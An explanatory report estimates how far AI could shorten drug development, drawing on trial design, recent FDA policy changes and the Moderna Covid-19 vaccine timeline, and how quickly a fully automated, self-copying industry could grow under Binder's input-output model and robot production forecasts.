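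Recruitment may be the safest part of a trial to speed up. AI could search medical records for eligible patients and find hospitals that see many of them. Companies can also run trials where patients are plentiful. In GEN's *Insilico plans pivotal trial for AI based IPF candidate*, Insilico's founder said the company chose China for Phase IIa because the country has many patients and enrols them very efficiently. But results from one country may not hold elsewhere, and the Phase IIa researchers called for larger trials with patients from around the world.

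Simulated control patients would reduce the number of people a trial has to find. In a trial with equal groups, half the volunteers don't get the new drug. If a model trained on past patients could predict how volunteers would fare without the drug, every volunteer could take it and the company could fill the treatment group in half the time. The results depend heavily on the model. In a comparison that Baser cites, one method of generating control patients matched the real group's typical time until the disease worsened in 89% to 98% of attempts, while another did so in only 6.5% to 38%.

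Matching past patients doesn't guarantee the right answer about a new drug either. Baser also describes two attempts to reproduce a heart failure trial from patient records. The randomised trial's hazard ratio was 0.81. A simple model gave 0.93, and a more elaborate one, which was better at predicting who would receive which treatment, gave 0.61. A company using the second model would have thought its drug about twice as effective as the trial found. The European Medicines Agency accepted a more cautious method in 2022. The trial keeps a real control group but uses a prediction for each patient to reduce random variation, so it needs somewhat fewer people.

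### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA began using its own AI assistant, Elsa, across the agency. It also announced vouchers that promise a decision on drugs it considers national priorities within one to two months. Cutting the review from 1.3 years to two months would speed up the 10.5-year process from Phase I to approval by a factor of about 1.1. Hurried reviewers might miss a problem that a slower review would have caught.

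In the biggest change, the FDA's leaders said in February 2026 that the agency would normally ask for one main trial plus supporting evidence instead of two main trials (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The law had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA can still ask for two. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

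Requiring a second trial protects very effectively against approving a useless drug by luck. At the 5% two-sided level, a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial, and a one in 1,600 chance of doing so in both. But some good drugs fail the second trial. If 60 of 100 drugs in Phase III work and each trial has 90% power, 54 good drugs and one useless one would pass a single trial, while about 49 good drugs and almost certainly no useless ones would pass two.

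On those numbers, relying on one trial looks reasonable, but they hold only if chance is the only source of error. A trial can also mislead because its patients were unusual or its staff guessed who was taking the drug, and a second trial with different people might reveal that. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies behind each approval had fallen steadily since 2016, and worries that the evidence has become weaker. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior officials also objected to how the FDA developed and announced the policy.

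The policy probably saves more money than time, since companies often run both trials at once. If the two trials would have competed for the same patients, dropping one could let the other recruit twice as fast. In the earlier example with a steady death rate, that would cut the wait by about 30%.

A separate plan, Operation Trialblazer, aims to start human testing sooner. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, reports that a pilot launched in September pairs drugmakers with research institutions. The institutions would help write and review the plans for first human trials, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*, so they might be too lenient in reviewing their own work. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, relays criticism that the plan leaves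 other avoidable delays in place while the US continues to lose trials to China.

A normal trial is impossible for treatments made for one patient or a handful. A draft policy from February 2026 would let the FDA rely partly on a "plausible mechanism" for such treatments (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). This could help people who would otherwise get no treatment. Applying the policy to common diseases would be dangerous, because the heartbeat drugs also had a plausible mechanism.

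Nobody knows how long these policies will last. The FDA has had an acting commissioner again since December 1, and some analysts expect no permanent one during President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). A company planning a trial that ends in 2031 has to guess which rules will apply then, and the cautious choice may be to run two trials anyway.

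### A century of biology in ten years?

Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Dario Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years start only after "powerful AI" exists (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024), by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

He argues that a small number of scientists make most of the important discoveries, often several each, so skill must matter a great deal and a huge supply of it should produce many more discoveries. He also attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, which the event formula supports. But he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one.

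Past drugs provide a rough test of Amodei's forecast, which requires progress to be at least five times faster, or 50 years of progress in ten. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years from the start of the underlying research to the first approved drug, with about 8 of those years in trials. If AI made the other 28 years of science ten times faster but didn't shorten the trials, the total would be 10.8 years, or 3.3 times faster.

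| Speed-up | Total time | Left for trials, if the earlier science takes 2.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (50 years in 10) | 7.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 times (100 years in 10, or 50 in 5) | 3.6 years | 10 months |
| 20 times (100 years in 5) | 1.8 years | None |

Reducing trials and review from 8 years to 4.4 seems achievable for strong drugs and diseases that respond quickly. Reducing them to ten months would require almost every drug to move nearly as fast as the fastest Covid-19 vaccines, which took eight months. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median of 7.3 years for medicines against infectious diseases. The tenfold gain in earlier science is also optimistic, because much of that work is waiting for cells and animals too.

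This test may be too strict, since it follows single discoveries from start to finish. Many promising drugs and half-finished lines of research already exist, and AI could start from these. If we measure progress by the number of discoveries rather than approved treatments, a century's worth could also arrive well before patients benefit from most of it.

The forecast is hardest to defend for diseases that develop slowly. A trial of a pill to prevent dementia might enrol 20,000 people in their fifties, of whom one in 500 would normally develop it each year. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, the trial would take about 23 years to reach the 844 cases it needs. With a ratio of 0.5 it would take only about three years, but a drug that acts on early damage might not change the number of diagnoses until long after that. An early marker in the blood could give an answer sooner, but researchers would first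 have to confirm that it is reliable by following treated people until they do or don't become ill. AI could learn something from old studies that stored blood samples and tracked their volunteers for decades, provided those volunteers took a drug with a similar effect.

Researchers are also poor at predicting what a drug will do in people. For multiple sclerosis drugs, the median time from first animal study was 9 years to approval and 11 years to failure, according to *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?*. An accurate simulation of human biology would remove most of the time wasted on drugs that fail, but building one would require measurements from people that nobody has yet made.

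The Phase II record suggests that AI has not solved this problem, but it mostly reflects AI from around 2020, because the drugs that have results today were designed years ago. Models have improved greatly since then. If laboratory work goes at Insilico's present speed and trials take as long as usual, a drug whose design starts now will finish Phase II in about 2035.

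## The Covid-19 vaccines

New medicines usually take many years to go from first human trial to approval, but in 2020 several Covid-19 vaccines did so in months. Governments and companies put speed ahead of almost everything except safety, so these vaccines are a good guide to how much a long process can be shortened.

One of the fastest vaccines came from Moderna, an American biotechnology company that worked with scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells that take up the mRNA make the spike protein found on the surface of the coronavirus, and the immune system learns to attack that protein.

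### From genome to authorisation in 342 days

Most of the dates below come from *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (2021), a statement to Congress by Moderna's president. Other sources provide the date the design was finished (Gigafact), the date the first batch shipped (Moderna), the start of Phase III (Miller, 2020, *mRNA-1273 Clinical Development Program*) and the efficacy result (Fortune, 2020).

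| Date in 2020 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | 0 | Chinese scientists published the virus's genome |
| January 13 | 2 | Moderna finished the design |
| February 7 | 27 | Moderna completed the first batch for human use |
| February 24 | 44 | Moderna shipped the batch to the NIH after testing it |
| March 16 | 65 | The first volunteer received a dose (Phase I) |
| May 29 | 139 | Phase II began |
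| July 27 | 198 | Phase III began |
| November 16 | 310 | Moderna announced that the vaccine was 94.5% effective |
| November 30 | 324 | Moderna applied for emergency authorisation |
| December 18 | 342 | The FDA authorised the vaccine |

The design took two of the 342 days, so an instant design would have shortened the total time by less than 1%. Making and checking the first batch took six weeks, and the first volunteer received a dose three weeks later. The efficacy result came eight months after that.

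Moderna's vaccine took nine months to go from first volunteer to emergency authorisation, about a tenth of the median 7.3 years for medicines against infectious diseases. However, emergency authorisation requires less evidence than a full licence. Moderna received its full licence in January 2022, after almost two years, which is about a quarter of the median.

### What went faster

In May 2020 the US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed to accelerate the development and production of Covid-19 vaccines. The programme backed six vaccines. The table draws mainly on GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US government's auditors.

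| What changed | In practice | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping phases | Moderna began Phase III while Phases I and II were still running | Money that a bad result would have wasted |
| Factories before results | Moderna delivered 17.8 million doses within two weeks of authorisation | Money that a bad result would have wasted |
| Public funding | The government committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 | Political will |
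| Quick review | The FDA decided in 18 days, against an average of 1.3 years for new drugs | Emergency powers and many reviewers |
| Priority | Vaccine makers got first call on trial sites and scarce supplies | Political will, and longer waits for others |

Companies usually run trials one after another because each phase costs more than the last, and the results of one phase might show that the next isn't worth paying for. One company told the GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing Phase II data before starting Phase III, but it spent three weeks on that review for its Covid-19 vaccine.

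Before Moderna could begin Phase III, it still needed safety and antibody results from Phase I volunteers who had received both doses, a safety report from Phase II, and proof that the vaccine protected animals, according to Miller. Overlapping the phases mostly removed waiting and financial caution, but it also had drawbacks. One company didn't take the time to find the lowest dose that worked, so it may have used more vaccine per person than necessary when doses were scarce.

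The government took on the financial risk in two ways. It gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for trials and manufacturing. Pfizer, which developed a similar vaccine with the German company BioNTech, took no government money for trials or manufacturing but had a government order for 100 million doses worth almost $2 billion, according to BioPharma Dive. Gas turbine makers are slow to expand partly because they have no comparable guarantee of demand.

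Regulators in Europe, Canada and Britain used rolling review, reading data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The FDA did something similar. Moderna applied with a median of seven weeks of follow-up and sent longer-term data a week later, while the FDA was still reviewing the first set.

The government gave priority ratings to 18 of the vaccine makers' supply contracts, much as it had given wartime shipyards priority for steel. The ratings put the vaccine makers ahead of other buyers but did not reduce the overall backlog. One factory still waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic.

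Filling the vials was another bottleneck. Moderna proposed putting up to 15 doses in each vial instead of 10, so the same equipment could package up to 50% more vaccine. This cost very little compared with a new factory, and AI might find improvements like this sooner.

### Waiting for infections and side effects

The phase III trial enrolled about 30,400 people at 99 American sites. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, in two doses 28 days apart. For the main result, researchers counted only cases that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so no volunteer could contribute to it until six weeks after the first dose.

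They then had to wait for people to catch Covid-19. The plan was to analyse the results after 53, 106 and 151 cases. FDA (2020) reports what happened:

| Data up to | Cases on placebo | Cases on vaccine | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7 | 90 | 5 | 94.5% |
| November 21 | 185 | 11 | 94.1% |

The trial could give an early result because the vaccine was highly effective. With only 53 cases, the trial would have succeeded only if the vaccine was at least 74% effective, according to BioPharma Dive. Showing that a weaker vaccine worked would have required more cases.

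The autumn surge in infections also sped up the trial, which recorded more cases in those two weeks of November than in all the time before. An earlier projection had put the 151st case in early 2021, according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s COVID-19 Vaccine Interim Readout Suggests 94.5% Efficacy*. It would take three weeks to accumulate 151 cases at the pace of those two weeks, and about seven months at a tenth of that infection rate.

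Countries that controlled the virus were therefore poor places to test a vaccine. Deccan Herald reported that Chinese companies ran their late-stage trials in countries such as Morocco and Peru because China had so few cases. Natalie Dean, an expert on vaccine trials, told the paper that she would still "rather be South Korea", which had kept infections low.

The FDA also wanted half the volunteers to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. Side effects plausibly linked to vaccines generally start within six weeks, and a shorter wait might have failed to show that protection faded quickly. The requirement probably ruled out authorisation before the presidential election on November 3, according to CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*. Two FDA officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid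 Vaccines* that public confidence would depend on rigorous standards, including the length of follow-up.

The waits for infections and for safety data ended at almost the same time. Moderna's trial passed 151 cases between November 7 and 21, and its median follow-up had passed two months by November 21. Faster infections alone would have brought authorisation forward very little, because the safety data would still have been incomplete.

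Faster recruitment would have helped with both. If everyone had received a first dose on July 27, they would all have reached two months of follow-up by October 24, about four weeks sooner. But recruitment took three months, partly because Moderna slowed it in September to find more Black and Hispanic volunteers. These groups had suffered badly in the pandemic, and a trial without enough of them would have been less convincing.

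### The years before the two-day design

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because researchers had already solved the hardest problems. The spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against the earlier shape work better. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) explains how researchers had learned to hold the protein in its earlier shape by replacing two of its amino acids. They had tested this on the related MERS virus and shown that an mRNA vaccine made this way protected mice. When the genome of the Covid-19 virus was released, they made the same two changes within 24 hours, without new experiments to confirm the design.

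According to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*, part of this knowledge came from work on other respiratory viruses, and research on yellow fever and dengue similarly sped up work on Zika vaccines.

Moderna had also spent ten years learning to make mRNA and deliver it into cells inside tiny particles of fat. It had raised more than $5 billion, worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, and produced over 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before the pandemic. By contrast, preparing a protein-based vaccine for human trials typically takes more than a year, according to Corbett and colleagues.

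Money and urgency were not enough without that preparation. Operation Warp Speed also backed Novavax's protein-based vaccine, but the US did not authorise it until July 2022. HIV is a stronger example. Researchers sequenced its genome in 1985, but four decades later there was still no approved vaccine, because the virus mutates quickly and hides inside cells.

AI might now shorten some of the preparation, for example by predicting a protein's shape and suggesting ways to stabilise it. Researchers would still need animal and human trials to find out whether the resulting antibodies protect anyone. Corbett and colleagues recommend doing this work in advance for the 24 other virus families known to infect humans. With that work done, AI could design a vaccine for a new virus very quickly, but judging by the 2020 timeline, testing would probably still take most of a year.

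### Infecting volunteers on purpose

A human challenge trial deliberately exposes vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the disease, so researchers don't have to wait for infections. It needs perhaps a hundred people instead of 30,000. Researchers had long used such trials for influenza and malaria, and in 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine based largely on one.

In March 2020 the philosopher Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed doing the same for Covid-19. They argued that young, healthy volunteers under close medical care could accept a small risk for a very large public benefit. The volunteers' risk of dying was probably around one in 10,000, roughly that of donating a kidney, which surgeons allow. More than 30,000 people said they were willing to take part.

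Opponents pointed out that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became very ill, and knew little about long-term effects. A death could have damaged trust in every vaccine. Testing young volunteers also couldn't show whether a vaccine protected the elderly, who needed it most.

Ordinary trials also depend on people falling ill. By November 21, 30 volunteers in Moderna's placebo group had developed severe Covid-19. Most people see a moral difference between this and deliberately infecting volunteers, but it isn't obvious that fewer people were harmed.

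The time a challenge trial would have saved depends mainly on how early preparations began. Researchers first have to grow a safe, pure supply of the virus and find a dose that infects people reliably. If these had been ready by June, volunteers could have received both vaccine doses that month and been exposed to the virus in mid-July, giving a result around the end of July, three and a half months before Moderna's. The British government funded the first Covid-19 challenge study in October 2020, and the first infections followed in March 2021. A similar project that began in April 2020 would have reached its first infections around September and would still have had to test a vaccine, so it might have saved a few weeks at most.

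Even with an early result, the FDA would still have needed safety data from thousands of people followed for two months after vaccination. Authorisation could have come much sooner only if the large trial had also started earlier or the FDA had accepted less follow-up. Factories also had few doses ready in the summer. But by mid-November more than 1,100 people a day were dying of Covid-19 in the US, so authorising the vaccine even a few weeks earlier could have saved many lives if there had been enough doses.

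In the British study, led by Imperial College London, researchers gave a tiny dose of the virus to 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29. About half became infected. Nobody became seriously ill, although most of those infected had problems with their sense of smell, some for months. The researchers learned how infection develops from the first day, but tested no vaccine and published their results only in 2022. The outcome supports the view that the risk to young volunteers was low, although 36 people are too few to rule out rare but serious harm.

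Challenge trials would have been more valuable if the virus had been rarer. For a new disease that has caused only scattered outbreaks, they may be the only quick way to find out whether a vaccine works.

### Would it work for a slow disease?

Money and political will could shorten the development of most drugs. In a typical ten-year programme, the final review and the gaps between trials together take about three years, and recruiting participants takes about four. If a government removed nearly all of those three years and companies recruited four times as fast, the programme would take about four years instead of ten.

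Few drugs could get that much help. Moderna could enrol almost any adult, while a trial for a rare cancer has to find people who have it. Vaccine makers also got priority over other projects, and a government can't give every drug priority.

AI could make the financial risks easier to accept. Suppose a factory costs $500 million and is useless if the drug fails. If one drug in ten succeeds, building every factory early wastes $4.5 billion for each success. If AI helped companies choose drugs so that half succeeded, the waste would fall to $500 million. More companies could then afford to overlap phases and build before they had results, even without a pandemic to justify it.

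None of this makes trial participants fall ill sooner. At November's pace, about 18% of Moderna's placebo group would have caught Covid-19 in a year, around 90 times the one-in-500 rate in the earlier example of a dementia trial. At that dementia rate, Moderna's trial would have needed nearly five years to reach 151 cases, even with an equally effective treatment. Researchers can't run a challenge trial for dementia instead, because they have no way to cause it in volunteers within weeks, and no ethics committee would let them do so.

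## A fully automated industry that builds copies of itself

Making steel, machines and power stations doesn't involve waiting for people to fall ill, so industry could in principle speed up much more than medicine. Today its growth is limited largely by the supply of workers. A company that orders a second factory still has to find people to staff it. If robots and AI could do every job, industry could build its own workforce along with everything else it needs. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

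Damon Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, even with no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace people. His estimate is the best argument that physical limits would not hold growth down for long.

### How an input-output table gives a growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from input-output tables, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief's 1945 projection of how much steel the US would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns, which economists call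 its capital.

In a made-up economy with a single industry, robots do all the work and companies reinvest everything they make. Each year the companies use $80 of capital to produce $100 of goods. Of these goods, $50 is used up as materials and energy, and $10 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $40 becomes new capital, so the industry grows at 40/80, or 50% a year.

In a real economy, the surplus also has to be of the right kind, since nobody can build a lathe out of spare haircuts. Binder therefore looks for the mix of industries in which all of them grow at the same rate with nothing left over:

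x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of about 400 industries. Ax is the output they use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx becomes new capital when everything grows at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g such an economy can sustain.

With American production methods from 2017 and free labour, the growth rate g is 0.61 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, or 1.1 years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gets similar rates for other rich countries, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The comparison excludes Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.

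Real economies grow far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Companies have little reason to build many more factories when there is nobody to work in them.

### Robots, mines and consumption

Binder then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the growth rate after each step under three assumptions about how many hours a week factories run.

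| What the estimate includes | Today's hours | Round the clock, with pauses for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Doubling time at the end | 3 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

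Binder expects robots to be cheap enough that they make little difference. A humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more cautious estimate of just under six months. Binder notes that most humanoids today cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but that factories make few of them and their parts resemble a car's.

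His own earlier table shows that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth significantly, although he writes in his August article that it would not. With factories running round the clock, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5. Growth is still very fast, but this is one of the larger effects in his analysis. The computing cost is also very uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could plausibly vary by four orders of magnitude. Replying to readers as djbinder, he accepts that growth could slow a lot if AI needed a thousand times more computing, although he expects the cost to fall quickly.

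Mining gets harder as people use up the best deposits. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, so miners must process four times as much rock for each tonne of metal. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder finds that doubling the capital needed for all mining, including oil and gas, cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.70.

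Oil is the more serious problem. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the reserves. If the economy switched to solar power with batteries, at the costs expected in 2030, growth before any lags would be 0.45, compared with 0.50 for nuclear power. The 0.70 in the table therefore looks too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, and the choice of energy source could matter as much as slow construction.

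Consumption has the largest effect, since whatever people consume can't become new factories. In his last step, Binder uses a standard economic model of how people weigh consumption now against consumption later, in which they reinvest a little over half of output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why consumption doesn't limit growth even more, because companies only produce what somebody wants and nobody buys a car every other day. This probably won't matter for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. His model doesn't cover whether the owners of the robots would sell to people who no longer earn wages.

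### What longer waits do to growth

A construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce. Binder uses the average wait for each dollar of materials, which is about half the construction time. If a factory takes a year to build, the first beams wait a year and the last ones hardly wait at all. With robots and computers included and factories running round the clock, he finds:

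| Average wait for buildings | Average wait for equipment | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 5 weeks | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| 2 years | 6 months | 0.46 | 1.5 years |

In the second row, buildings take a year to complete, and in the third they take four years. Binder assumes three to six months and leaves out permits. If he is wrong about both, the third row may be more accurate, but even in that row the economy doubles in a year and a half.

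A simple formula, which is only an illustration, shows what even longer waits would do. Suppose all capital takes L years to start working. The capital that starts up today is what industry made L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). Without a lag, industry would grow at 0.79 a year, so

g = 0.79 · e^(−gL), or g · e^(gL) = 0.79

For L = 5, g = 0.24, because industry five years earlier was 30% of its present size, and 30% of 0.79 is 0.24.

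| Lag on all capital | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years |

The formula agrees well with Binder's full calculation. The average of two years for buildings and six months for equipment is 1.25 years, and the formula then gives 0.45, compared with his 0.46.

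A five-year average lag is a harsh assumption, because it means that every machine tool and lorry takes as long to build as the Vogtle 3 reactor, which was under construction for ten years. Even so, output would grow by 27% a year, doubling every 2.9 years. To bring growth down to 2% a year, the lag would have to be about 184 years. Slow construction alone therefore can't keep a fully automated, self-copying industry close to today's growth rates. It slows growth more when combined with other obstacles. For example, if the industry runs on solar power and batteries, the same five-year lag gives a doubling time of 3.8 years.

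Waiting for a permit affects growth differently from waiting for construction, because developers have little capital tied up before building starts. If permits take four years, companies can apply now for the plants they will be able to afford in four years. The first plants come four years late, but growth afterwards needn't be any slower. This would be difficult in practice, because if industry doubled every year, companies would have to apply for 16 times as many plants as they were starting to build, and officials would have to believe that the companies intended to build them all.

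A limit on the number of permits issued each year would slow growth far more than a long wait for each one. Suppose a country has 100 power plants and its officials can approve ten more a year. Capacity grows by 10% in the first year but by only 5% a year once there are 200 plants, however fast robots can build. Growth can continue at Binder's rates only if the capacity for approvals, inspections and grid studies grows as fast as industry. AI could do much of that work if the law allows it to make or prepare the decisions.

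### Getting there from today's economy

Binder's growth rates apply to an industry that already has the right mix of factories, and today's economy has a very different mix. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% of US output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates the fastest way to make that shift without cutting anyone's present consumption.

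Machinery and metal output double within months in this calculation, because the economy makes so little of them now that it can easily divert resources to them. Electricity grows slowest of the key sectors because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less to divert from elsewhere, and because power plants need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Since every other industry needs power, Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the whole economy's growth. The table gives the years until electricity output first doubles, with factories running round the clock.

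| Most that the economy can reinvest | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Half of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers about four years realistic for the first doubling. With half of output reinvested and a half-year lag, the second takes only another 2.3 years, because by then the economy makes many more capital goods.

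Lags matter more here than in the steady state, because the economy has to build equipment factories before it can build most of the power plants. Each extra year of lag adds about three years to the first doubling. If developers spent their money evenly over the 35 months between a typical US power plant's connection agreement and its opening, the average lag would be about a year and a half. If the whole economy had that lag, electricity would take about seven years to double.

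These estimates also start counting only at year zero, when robots and AI can already do every job at a competitive cost, and they assume that investors respond at once. Binder acknowledges that real investors may hesitate and that the first robot-built factories may take longer than later ones. But companies will probably have automated a lot and expanded machinery production before year zero, which would give the economy a head start.

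Investors could start small. In a simpler version of the model, they put 13% of GDP a year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1% instead, output doubles in about twelve years. The delay is only about seven years because the sector's growth compounds. Both results assume that the sector can buy the turbines, chips and machine tools it needs at the start, which seems optimistic given today's waiting lists.

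### Human workers with AI managers

Large gains might come before robots can do most physical work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes three stages. In the first, people do the physical work while AI tells them how. In the second, robots take over this work and build more robot factories. In the third, extremely small machines build things from the atomic scale up.

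The first stage needs no new hardware beyond phones or headsets with cameras and microphones. AI could watch each worker, give advice in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
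| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers switch to physical jobs |

Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round down to ten. They call the paper a rough research note, and the estimate looks too high. Some top firms have better machines or a better location, which other firms can't get from advice. Ten times as much output also takes roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, and at first most of that output would have to come from existing machines. Judging by Binder's figures, running every American plant every hour of the week would perhaps double output. Any further gain would have to wait for new plants or come from using materials and machines much more efficiently.

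A smaller gain would still matter a lot for the delays examined here. A shortage of experienced crews slows construction of American chip factories and reactors, and a newcomer with a good AI instructor might become useful in weeks. If AI-directed crews finished buildings in half the time, construction delays would shrink even before capable robots were available.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology. The first compares the value US manufacturing adds each year with the capital it uses, which gives a doubling time of about two years before adjustments. The second estimates that a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months, then lengthens this because new factories cost more than rented space. After adjustments, both methods give about a year, although they say only "a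 few years" in their final summary. For comparison, the world's robot population most recently took six years to double.

After that, they expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Eventually the number of robots might double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats do. Living things show that physics allows such speeds, but no one has built a machine that comes close to copying itself this way. The third stage is therefore much more speculative than the first two, and the second could start slowly whether or not the third ever happens.

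### How many robots can factories make?

For all this to happen, factories have to make robots in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that yearly output doubles about every three years on average across the types of robot they studied, but the rate varies enormously by type.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
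|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid output has continued to grow fast. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists counts for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Another Chinese industry body put China's figure above 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Even the lowest count is higher than Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025. Morgan Stanley raised its full-year forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026).

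Precision gears are the part most likely to run short. A motor spins fast but with little force, so each large joint needs a compact gearbox, called a reducer, that lowers the speed and increases the force. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six. Existing factories could therefore supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought every reducer. If humanoid production doubled every six to nine months, it would reach that limit in roughly two years.

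Gear makers can expand before then. Gear reducers need much less precision than chips and no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. About 20 factories the size of car plants could produce 10 million a year. Such a factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries, unless a company converts an existing car plant.

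A humanoid robot that worked nearly all the time would work as many hours as about four people, so ten million of them could replace 40 million workers. That is about 1% of the world's workforce but nearly twice the number of people who work in US manufacturing and construction. This supports Binder's view that industry needs relatively few robots to start copying itself. In his model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, which is ambitious but not far outside Denain and Rivière's range. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, whereas capable robots could help build the later factories.

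These figures count all robots, useful or not. According to Denain and Rivière, most of today's humanoids can't do much productive work, and buyers mainly want them for research or publicity. Makers in China have begun using them on trial factory lines. Binder argues that the hardware is already good enough, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s and have also used such machines to perform surgery. He says an AI that can do every remote job could also operate these machines. His argument is reasonable for many tasks, but companies accepted the slowness of remote control only where a person couldn't go. To replace a pipe installer, a robot has to work quickly, cheaply and for thousands of hours without a breakdown.

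### Jobs that people still have to do

One person who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this. He says economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

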